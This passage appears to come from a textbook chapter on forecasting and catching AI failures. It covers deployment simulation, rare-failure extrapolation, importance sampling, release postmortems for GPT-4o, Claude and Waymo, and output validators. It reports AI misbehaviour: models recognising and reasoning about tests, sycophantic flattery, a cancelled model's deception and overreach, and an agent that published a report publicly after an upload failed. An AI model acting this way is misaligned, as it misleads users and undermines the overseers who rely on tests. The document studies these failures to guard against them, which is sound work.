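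Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, was the most common misaligned behaviour the study found in any model. When Williams and colleagues later simulated that release, their automated search found the behaviour, so the method could have warned OpenAI before the release. This is encouraging, but it is only one success, and the behaviour was very common.

The forecast for GPT-5.4 was much less accurate. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall by 85 per cent, from 11 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 to 1.7 for GPT-5.4. Instead it more than tripled to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. In a service that gives 10 million replies a day, a developer relying on the simulation would have expected 170 cases a day and got 3,520.

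To find out why, the team had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. A faithful simulation would have produced the same failure rates as the real service. The rates differed for the kinds of failure with the largest errors, so most of the error came from the simulation's set-up rather than from the use of older conversations. Without this problem, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that a difference in the software that generated the replies caused the problem. OpenAI has since corrected that difference.

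OpenAI now uses deployment simulation routinely. In July 2026, it forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce disallowed sexual content in 0.07 per cent of replies, up from 0.05 per cent for GPT-5.5, and judged the rate low enough for release. It simulated both models so that errors in the set-up would affect both figures equally. When it repeated its check of a model on that model's own conversations, the median error had fallen to a factor of 1.2. But the evidence that its forecasts have improved is still indirect, because it had changed the simulation too much to fairly compare its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened.

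### Agents and outside auditors

Replaying conversations is harder when the model is an agent that edits files, runs programs and sends requests. The files and websites may have changed since the original conversation, and an unreleased model working on live systems could cause the damage that the developer wants to predict.

Williams and colleagues had a second AI model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to online services. They then gave a judge based on GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated ending to the same task and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator lacked these aids and 49.5 per cent when it had all of them, about what guessing would produce. The team had tuned the simulator against this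 judge, so a different judge might do better.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported a simulation that used more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. In the simulation, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Outsiders can't access OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues tried the method on 100,000 WildChat conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat predictions correctly identified which of two models would do better 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In a companion post, OpenAI says that 95 per cent of the WildChat predictions were within about a factor of 11 of the real rate. This is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but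 not to detect a 50 per cent increase in a failure's rate.

### Whether a model can tell that it is being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in real use. To measure this *test recognition*, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it, in separate sessions, whether each came from a test or from real use. The model labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the traditional test runs as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones.

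The detector relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

These results show that traditional tests look very different from real conversations. They don't show that GPT-5.2 noticed the difference while it was working, because the researchers told the detector to look for a difference and gave it the finished transcript. They also don't show that noticing changes what the model does. A model that recognises a mathematics competition problem will probably solve it the same way as any other problem.

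The team therefore also had AI monitors read GPT-5.2's chain of thought. In 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of runs in tests for scheming and reward hacking, the model wrote that it was being tested, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations. It reasoned about how someone might be overseeing or grading it in 62 to 76 per cent of those runs, compared with 0.12 per cent of real conversations. The monitors also judged that such thoughts influenced the model's decisions more in these tests than in the simulation. That judgement is better evidence of changed behaviour, though it assumes that the written reasoning reflects how the model decides. A more direct experiment would give a model the same task with and without signs of a test, much as Højmark and colleagues varied what a model believed about its grader.

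In an article on earlier models, OpenAI says that models' awareness of being tested has influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, after testing GPT-6 Astra, said the model recognised tests so often that its low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment.

Deployment simulation reduces this problem. If a model classifies simulated and real conversations as tests equally often, any effect on its behaviour should be about the same in both. But in this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. In a real forecast, the new model continues an older model's conversations and might detect that the earlier replies differ from those it would write.

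### Extrapolating from the worst cases

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each prompt is to cause a failure, whereas a simulation can only count the failures that happen. Researchers can estimate this likelihood by running the prompt repeatedly, or they can calculate the probability of a particular bad reply from the probabilities the model gives to each word in it.

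Suppose a developer estimates the probability of failure for each of 1,000 test prompts and sorts the prompts by that probability. The highest value is a rough estimate for the worst prompt in any 1,000, and the tenth highest for the worst in any 100. Let *Q*(*n*) be the value such that only one prompt in *n* has a higher probability of failure. The developer can estimate *Q*(100) and *Q*(1,000) from the test, but wants to know *Q*(*n*) for *n* in the millions, because users will send millions of prompts.

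Jones and colleagues found that *Q*(*n*) often grows in a regular way. Their method plots −log(−log *Q*(*n*)) against log *n*, fits a straight line to the ten riskiest test prompts, and extends it. This is equivalent to:

**−log Q(n) ≈ C / nᵏ**

The fitted line determines the constants *C* and *k*. On this formula, each tenfold increase in *n* divides −log *Q*(*n*) by the same amount. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 fails once in 10⁸ tries and the worst in 1,000 fails once in 10⁶. The exponent has fallen from 8 to 6, or by a quarter, so it should fall by another quarter at each further step:

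| Number of prompts | Exponent | Failure probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | 2.5 | 1 in 340 |
| 10 million | 1.9 | 1 in 79 |

A developer who tried each of the 1,000 test prompts once would almost certainly see no failures. Yet the forecast is that among 10 million prompts, at least one will probably cause a failure about once in 79 tries.

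To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 prompts asking for dangerous information, fitted the line to a small share of them, and predicted the worst of the rest. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all settings, from 100 to 1,000 test prompts, 72 per cent were that close. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of 50, so the other 28 per cent must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, a factor of about 3,000. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

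Most of these forecasts were of the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence. In a smaller experiment, the researchers generated whole replies and checked them for a key word, and their forecasts were off by an average factor of only 1.5. They never tested an extrapolation of more than a thousandfold, and their test prompts always came from the same source as the prompts for which they were predicting the model's behavior.

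### Training a model to fail predictably

The forecast can be badly wrong if real use includes a rare kind of prompt that the test doesn't. Suppose one user in 50,000 writes in a code that makes the model ignore its instructions. A test of 1,000 prompts will probably contain no such prompts, so the line through its ten riskiest prompts will reflect only ordinary use.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the forecast was also too low on real prompts. They took WildChat prompts marked as toxic and calculated the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tried, the worst prompt was more likely to produce such a reply than forecast. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

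The researchers therefore proposed changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a collection of prompts into a small test set and a larger set that represented real use. They used the test set to forecast the highest risks in the larger set, then adjusted the model to make the forecast more accurate.

A model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In one experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. Training it only for predictability cut the squared forecast error from 2.9 to 0.33, but raised the highest probability of a leak from about 11 per cent to over 50 per cent. Schwarzer and Niekum then blocked training adjustments that would raise a prompt's risk. With this safeguard, training reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far less likely. In a second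 experiment, where an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps, the error fell by a factor of 14.

An early attempt to train the model on the toxic WildChat prompts wrecked its replies. A later attempt, which changed the model as little as possible, reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of 3.2. It improved the forecast for 33 of 40 groups of prompts that the model hadn't trained on.

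In the two main experiments, the researchers deliberately included a rare, risky kind of task that the test usually missed, so their method had a lot to correct. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method would work on the best models of late 2026. A model might also learn to lower its measured risk without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in the reply, where the risk score wouldn't detect it. Schwarzer and Niekum checked thousands of longer replies for this and found no leaks after training.

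### Making rare failures common and correcting for it

*Importance sampling* is an older statistical method for estimating the probability of rare events. To apply it to a language model, researchers alter a copy of the model so that it fails much more often. They generate replies with the altered copy and give each failure a weight that corrects for how much more likely the alteration made it. If *x*₁ to *x*ₖ are the replies, *p* is a reply's probability under the original model and *q* is its probability under the altered one, then:

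**estimated failure rate = (1/k) × the sum, over all failed replies, of p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)**

The correction works because a reply that appears with probability *q* is weighted by *p*/*q*, so its average contribution is *q* × *p*/*q* = *p*.

Suppose a shop closes at 6 pm, but its chatbot very occasionally gives the wrong time:

| Wrong reply | Probability, original model | Probability, altered model | Weight |
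|---|---|---|---|
| "7 pm" | 0.00008 | 0.1 | 0.0008 |
| "5 pm" | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.0002 |

Out of 1,000 replies from the altered model, about 100 will give "7 pm" and 100 will give "5 pm". Their weights add up to 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.0001, or one failure in 10,000 replies, which is the original model's true failure rate. The estimate would typically be off by about 8 per cent, and getting the same precision from the original model would take about 1.7 million replies. With only 1,000 replies from the original model, the shop would have a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failures.

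The altered model must be able to produce every failure that the original can. If it never generated "5 pm", the estimate would be 0.00008, which is 20 per cent too low, and testers could not detect the error from the results.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling on five small language models and 313 harmful requests. Its estimates were similar to the failure rates in 10,000 ordinary replies to each request, but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies. About 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. This gain is much smaller than in the shop example, where the researcher knows every wrong answer and the altered model makes each of them common.

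As in Broadwater's tests, repetition exposed many more failures. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful reply to 1.6 per cent of the requests when the researchers tried each one once and had the model always choose the most probable next word. When they had it sample words at random instead and tried each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74 per cent of the requests.

Each of these estimates applies to one exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more likely to produce a harmful reply. For one request, the worst rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19 per cent. To predict a failure rate in use, a developer would therefore need estimates for many prompts, chosen to match what people ask.

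The researchers also used their estimates for 30 per cent of the reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the rest, and the predictions were accurate. But they had split the rewordings at random, so most of the remaining requests were new versions of ones they had already measured, whereas real users will also ask about other things.

The method requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test. A wrong closing time does no harm in a laboratory, but an agent that can send real emails or delete files would need to be carefully isolated.

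### Failures too rare for the simulation

OpenAI says that its deployment simulations can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, and say that a simulation of one million is unlikely to include it. The chance that it appears at least once is:

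**1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%**

The simulation would therefore miss the failure about nine times out of ten, while a service with 10 million conversations a day would have one such failure a day on average. The developer would have to simulate about 30 million conversations for a 95 per cent chance of the failure appearing at least once, and someone would still have to notice it. Williams and colleagues assume that their automated search will find any new kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times. This failure would take an average of 100 million conversations to appear that often.

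One proposal is to replay more of the conversations that are likely to cause trouble, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling, as in importance sampling. This could make some rare failures measurable without a much larger simulation. It wouldn't help with a failure that depends on something the old conversations don't contain, such as a tool that only the new model has. Developers need tests designed for the new tool to find such a failure before release. Otherwise, they will have to find it in live traffic.

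## AI releases that passed their tests and failed in use

AI companies sometimes publish accounts of releases that did well in testing and then failed in use. Three of these accounts, one from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, include enough dates and technical detail to show what changed, who noticed the problem and why the tests missed it. Waymo's failures at freeway closures are an example of the same problem with vehicles.

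### An update that made ChatGPT too agreeable

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more *sycophantic* (too eager to please). It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had developed several changes separately, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reinforcement learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

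An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid reply scores 8 out of 10 on the main reward and 5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. Training favours the reply with the higher weighted average:

| Weight of user approval | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Two changes that each raise the weight of user approval by 20 percentage points would look harmless separately, but together they would make training reward flattery.

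OpenAI also tested the combined model's personality and its skills, such as mathematics and coding, and the results generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI then ran an *A/B test*, which gives some users a new version and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one. The small group who tried the update seemed to like it.

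Some of the experts who talk to each new model before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec discourages it. The company relied on the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later described as the wrong call.

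The A/B test used user approval as its oracle, which was unsuitable because the new reward had trained the model to win that approval. A trial with a hundred times as many users would have measured approval more precisely without revealing that the model was too agreeable. The experts' unease was more independent evidence, though its value is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't say how often its experts have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

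OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, usage and feedback had shown that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night, engineers reduced the harm by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday, they began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the measurements looked good.

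### Three faults in the software that runs Claude

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's model Claude began complaining that its answers had become worse. Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and opened an investigation only in late August, when they had become more frequent. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes them to three faults, all in the software and servers that run the model.

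On 5 August, the service started sending about 0.8 per cent of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which engineers had set up for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how the service spread its workload accidentally raised that share, which peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. A user's later messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got many poor replies in a row while others noticed nothing.

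The output corruption began on 25 August, when Anthropic put a faulty configuration on some of its servers. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to words that didn't belong, so an answer in English might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The remaining fault was in a compiler and had been there for some time. Before choosing each word, Anthropic's software finds the most probable candidates. In December 2024, engineers had noticed that on one type of chip the software sometimes dropped the most probable word. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit numbers. In the 16-bit format, for example, 0.4000 and 0.4005 both become about 0.4004, so two steps could rank different words first. The engineers added a workaround.

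On 26 August 2025, Anthropic released code that fixed the rounding problem and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in the compiler's fast, approximate method for finding the most probable words. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model set-ups and certain numbers of requests processed together. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the fault was dormant until removing the workaround made it active.

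The compiler fault was hard to reproduce because its effects could change depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic withdrew the new code from the model Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and from Opus 3 on 12 September. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but withdrew the code there too as a precaution. It then switched to an exact method of finding the most probable words, which was slightly less efficient.

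Before a release, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try the system, and gives the new version to a small group. It says its evaluations didn't capture the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

By a rough calculation, a benchmark could have revealed little about the misrouting in its early weeks. Suppose that Claude normally solves 80 per cent of a benchmark's tasks, and that a misrouted request makes it fail half of those it would otherwise have solved. With 0.8 per cent of requests misrouted, the score would fall by only about 0.3 percentage points. If each run used 1,000 fresh tasks, the scores of two runs would typically differ by about 1.8 points by chance alone, and detecting the fall reliably would take more than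 200,000 tasks per run. With 16 per cent misrouted, the score would fall by 6.4 points, which 1,000 tasks would probably reveal. But someone would have had to run them through the live service during the worst hour, because the fault was in the routing. Anthropic has since said that it will continuously run quality evaluations on its live systems.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Complaints about Claude Code increased again in March 2026. Anthropic blamed three changes to Claude Code and two related products in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Customers whose own software sent requests directly to the model were not affected.

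On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning setting from high to medium. At the high setting, the model sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests of the medium setting had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent and said they would rather wait. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. The tests had correctly shown a loss of quality, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind.

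A change to Claude Code on 26 March contained a programming mistake. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, it deleted reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

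Several human and automated code reviews failed to catch the mistake. So did *unit tests*, which check small pieces of code, *end-to-end tests*, which check the whole product, and a period of use by Anthropic's own staff. A test could trigger the fault only by imitating an hour's break. It then had to continue until at least the second turn after the break, because a correct version would also have deleted the old reasoning on the first.

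Two unrelated experiments made the fault still harder to find. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which happened to suppress the fault in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they released a fix on 10 April, 15 days after the original change.

Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its AI code-review tool. With access to all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the mistake, while the older Opus 4.6 didn't. The result suggests that some of the earlier reviews failed because the reviewer couldn't see enough of the code. But the test covered a single fault that the engineers already knew about, so it doesn't show how many others the tool would find or how many false alarms it would raise.

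The last change was a line in Claude Code's system prompt, which Anthropic added on 16 April to make a wordy new model briefer. It set limits of 25 words between tool uses and, unless the task needed more, 100 words in a final reply. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

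Anyone who runs many evaluations should expect a few scores to drop by chance, and Anthropic hasn't said how large this evaluation was. The drop is more convincing because it appeared in two models. Removing the line was also a low-risk precaution, since the company would lose only some brevity if the drop was due to chance.

### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly entered freeway construction zones in 2026. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, this happened once in Phoenix on 11 April and five times on 19 April, when cars drove past ramp-closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some operational changes. After those changes, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo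 concluded that its software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

A Bay Area rider wrote that his Waymo had driven through cones and around trucks at high speed while the police chased it (SFist, 2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, the day after the seven incidents.

These failures came in clusters, which is likely when a whole fleet runs the same software. If one car fails at a closure, the next to arrive will probably fail there too. The Poisson model treats failures as independent, so it would underestimate the chance of seven failures in a day.

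Between 16 and 29 June, Waymo updated all 3,871 affected vehicles. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June. But on 5 November three cars entered the closure near Burlingame, which led California to bar Waymo from its freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes how, on 6 November, another car tried to pass police vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including those outside California.

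Waymo filed two further recalls on 19 November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo already had a remedy for cars that misjudged an officer's hand signals but was still working on one for closed lanes.

Waymo's July recall report lists the incidents and the corrections, but not the tests the original or corrected software had passed. It is unclear, then, whether those tests left out closures like the one at Burlingame or included them without detecting the problem. Construction crews arrange cones, signs and vehicles in many ways, so a correction can work at every closure in the test set and still fail at the next one on the road. Going back to the older software wouldn't have helped, because it had the same weakness. Waymo instead changed the operational profile by taking its driverless cars off freeways.

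Another of Waymo's repairs may have failed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* concerns cars that didn't wait properly for stopped school buses. It covers software released on or after 20 August 2025 and before 5 November. Waymo's monitoring identified an incident on 22 September. NHTSA is now investigating whether an update in late 2025 solved the problem. According to Claims Journal, most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

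### Why the tests missed these failures

The eight failures had different causes, and several had more than one:

| Failure | Location of the fault | Why it got through | Time from release to repair or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | Trained model | No test for it; changes interacted | 5 days |
| Misrouted Claude requests | Routing software | Evaluations too insensitive; another change made it worse | 30 days |
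| Corrupted Claude output | Server configuration | No check for stray characters | 8 days |
| Claude's most probable words dropped | Compiler | Repair removed a workaround; rare conditions | 9 to 17 days |
| Less reasoning in Claude Code | Product setting | Tests showed the loss; Anthropic misjudged its importance | 34 days |
| Deleted reasoning in Claude Code | Session-handling code | Needed an hour's break; experiments hid it | 15 days |
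| Word limits in Claude Code | System prompt | Evaluations too narrow; prompt changes interacted | 4 days |
| Waymo cars in closed lanes | Driving system | Unusual road conditions; tests unpublished | No lasting repair by 20 November 2026 |

Developers can easily add a missing test once a failure has shown them what to look for. OpenAI can now measure sycophancy, and Anthropic checks for unexpected characters before a release. Like any tests based on past failures, these may miss new kinds of failure.

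Interactions are harder to test for because changes can combine in so many ways. Ten changes form 1,013 different groups of two or more. A company can avoid most of this work by testing only the combination it plans to release, as OpenAI did, but that test still has to measure the right behaviour. It also goes out of date when someone changes another part of the system. For example, the routing fault had been in service for more than three weeks when the workload change of 29 August made it much worse.

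Among the seven failures in OpenAI's and Anthropic's products, only the GPT-4o failure clearly came from a trained model. The word limits in the prompt are a less clear case, because the prompt is part of the surrounding system, but the damage came from how the model responded to an instruction that looks reasonable to a person. Waymo hasn't said how much of its problem lay in trained networks and how much in conventional code.

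The location of a fault affects how engineers can repair it. Once Anthropic had found the mistakes in its routing and session-handling code, it could correct them directly. The fault in OpenAI's model came from training, so there was no line of code to correct, and OpenAI went back to the old model while it investigated which parts of the training were responsible. Users got worse answers from both kinds of fault. Testing the model by itself couldn't have revealed the deleted reasoning, because the fault was in Claude Code. Many Anthropic staff had also been using a different version of Claude Code from the one customers had, and the company has promised to move more of them to the public version.

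### Failures and cancellations that become public

The cases don't show how common each cause is, because companies choose most of what they publish about their failures. Two of the three AI accounts come from Anthropic, which said in its 2025 account that it doesn't usually share so much technical detail. Federal rules require Waymo's recall reports. In every case, users or the company's own monitoring also noticed that something was wrong. A failure that causes no complaints may never appear in a report. The repair times are probably too short as well, because they leave out faults that nobody has found.

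The public also rarely hears about a model that fails its tests and never reaches customers. GPT-6.1 Astra is an exception. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026). OpenAI confirmed this only after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported the cancellation. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, so cancelling it probably had a real commercial cost.

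The decision also suggests that OpenAI had changed how it used its tests. In its 2025 account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that it used evaluations of deception more to track progress than to block launches, but sixteen months later, evidence of deception helped to stop a launch.

Bad results from alignment tests deserve more weight than good ones. Apollo Research doubted GPT-6 Astra's good results because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. That concern matters much less when a model misbehaves. If a model deceives its testers even when it may know they are watching, there is little reason to expect more honesty in ordinary use. An artificial test can still provoke behaviour that would never occur with real users, so some releases will be cancelled unnecessarily. Nobody can check whether GPT-6.1 Astra was one of them, because it never went into public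 use.

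## Checking each output before it takes effect

Even a well-tested release will sometimes produce a wrong output. Output validation can stop many of these errors before they cause harm. A system that handles money or important data usually needs several *validators*, or checkers, in a row, because each kind misses errors that another can catch.

### Five checks on a refund

Suppose a customer tells a shop's AI assistant that a $40 kettle arrived broken. The assistant drafts a refund with an order number, an amount and a reason. The draft goes through five checks before the shop pays the refund.

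First, a short program runs a *format check*, confirming that the order number has the right number of digits and that the amount is a positive number. This catches garbled drafts with very little computation, but it would accept a refund of $4,000 for the kettle. If the check rejects a draft, the assistant can try again.

*Hard rules* then limit what the assistant may do. The shop might require a person's approval for any refund over $100 and cap the day's total at $2,000. These limits would stop the $4,000 refund but not one for $90. A rule for a database might block any command that deletes more than 50 rows. A draft that breaks a rule should go to a person or stop there, because an AI agent that is made to try again may look for another way to reach the same goal. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which an upload to an internal drive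 failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.

Next, a program compares the draft with the shop's records. The records show that the customer paid $40, so the $90 draft fails. They can't show whether the kettle is broken, and if the recorded price is wrong, a wrong refund will pass the check. When the draft and the records don't match, the system can fall back on a safe default, such as leaving the order unchanged and telling the customer that staff will reply.

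Some questions don't fit a rule, such as whether the customer's message describes damage that the shop's policy covers. For these the shop can use a *classifier*, a model trained on labelled examples, or a *model judge*, a general language model with written instructions. Either one can accept a believable false story. Both also reject some good drafts, so a person should usually review the drafts they reject. In other systems the best response is a refusal. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends that an assistant meant only to explain clinical research software refuse or redirect questions about diagnosis and treatment.

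*Human approval* comes last, for refunds that are large, unusual or hard to reverse. An employee can ask for a photograph of the kettle and take over the conversation if the customer's story isn't credible. But people are slow and expensive, and they become less attentive when they have too many refunds to approve.

Retries need a limit at every stage. Suppose something in a message makes the assistant draft a wrong refund every time, and the checks have a 90 per cent chance of catching each wrong draft. If the assistant may try five times, a wrong refund has a 41 per cent chance of getting through.

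### When checking is easier than doing the work

Many useful checks are easier than the work they check. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. Similarly, the assistant has to interpret a rambling complaint to draft the refund, while the program that checks the amount only has to look up a price.

A model judge also does well when it can compare an output with a reliable answer. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions that had official answers. It accepted only about 3 per cent of the answers that people considered wrong, but it also rejected 15 per cent of the good ones, sometimes because they were correct but not specific enough.

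Deployed systems rarely have a known correct answer to compare an output against, so checking the output can be as hard as doing the work. To find out whether a summary of a 300-page contract leaves out an important clause, someone has to read the contract.

Checking can also become harder as the AI system improves. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared 15 automatic evaluators with experts who reviewed the work of four web-browsing agents. All 15 accepted the strongest agent's failures more often than the other agents' failures on the same tasks, by an average of five percentage points. Four agents are too few to establish a trend, but Li found the same pattern among 35 entries in a coding benchmark, where the evaluators saw each proposed repair without its test results. The better agents' failed repairs were presumably more convincing.

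A judge can match human reviewers' overall pass rate and still pass outputs that they would fail. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and human reviewers assessed 245 attempts by AI agents to recover from an earlier mistake. Both passed 29 attempts, but only 22 of these were the same. By the reviewers' standard, the model wrongly passed seven attempts and wrongly failed seven others. These errors cancel out in an estimate of the overall success rate, but they matter for a validator, which has to judge each output correctly.

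### What gets through and what gets flagged

Suppose 2 per cent of an AI system's outputs are wrong. A validator detects 90 per cent of the wrong ones and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the correct ones. Out of 10,000 outputs:

| | Wrong outputs | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Validator flags them | 180 | 490 |
| Validator passes them | 20 | 9,310 |

Only 0.2 per cent of all outputs are now errors that pass, a tenth of the original rate. But of the 670 outputs that the validator flags, only 180, or 27 per cent, are wrong. The general formula is:

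**share of flags that are right = (error rate × detection rate) / (error rate × detection rate + (1 − error rate) × false-alarm rate)**

The low share surprises many people because the validator seems accurate. There are so many correct outputs that even a low rate of false alarms produces a large number of them. If the AI system improves until only 0.2 per cent of its outputs are wrong, the share falls to 3.5 per cent, and an employee who reviews the flags would see about 28 false alarms for each real error.

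*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) describes a model judge that checked 855 cases for breaches of confidentiality by AI agents. It found 61 of the 62 breaches but also flagged 95 cases that weren't breaches, so only 39 per cent of its flags were correct.

The operator can add a second, equally good validator in two ways. It can check the outputs that the first one passed, which catches more errors, or it can check the ones that the first one flagged, which removes false alarms. If the two validators make their mistakes independently, the results for 10,000 outputs are:

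| Arrangement | Errors that pass | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One validator | 20 | 490 | 27% |
| Second checks what the first passed | 2 | 956 | 17% |
| Second checks what the first flagged | 38 | 25 | 87% |

Outputs that trigger irreversible actions are worth checking again after they pass the first check. The second check reduces the errors that get through to 0.02 per cent of all outputs, but it nearly doubles the false alarms.

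When the second validator is expensive, running it only on outputs flagged by the first saves money. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, used a cheap classifier to flag replies in which a chatbot claimed to have emotions, encouraged users to become attached to it, or showed other risky behaviours. A model judge then reviewed only the flagged replies. This reduced calls to the judge by 73 per cent on test data and by 97 per cent on WildChat, which contains far fewer such replies. Compared with using the judge alone, the share of flags that were correct rose from 80 to 86 per cent, while the share of risky replies caught fell from 78 to 76 per cent.

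The 0.02 per cent figure holds only if the two validators miss errors independently. If the second validator catches only half of the errors that the first one missed, errors that pass both make up 0.1 per cent of all outputs, five times the original figure.

### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

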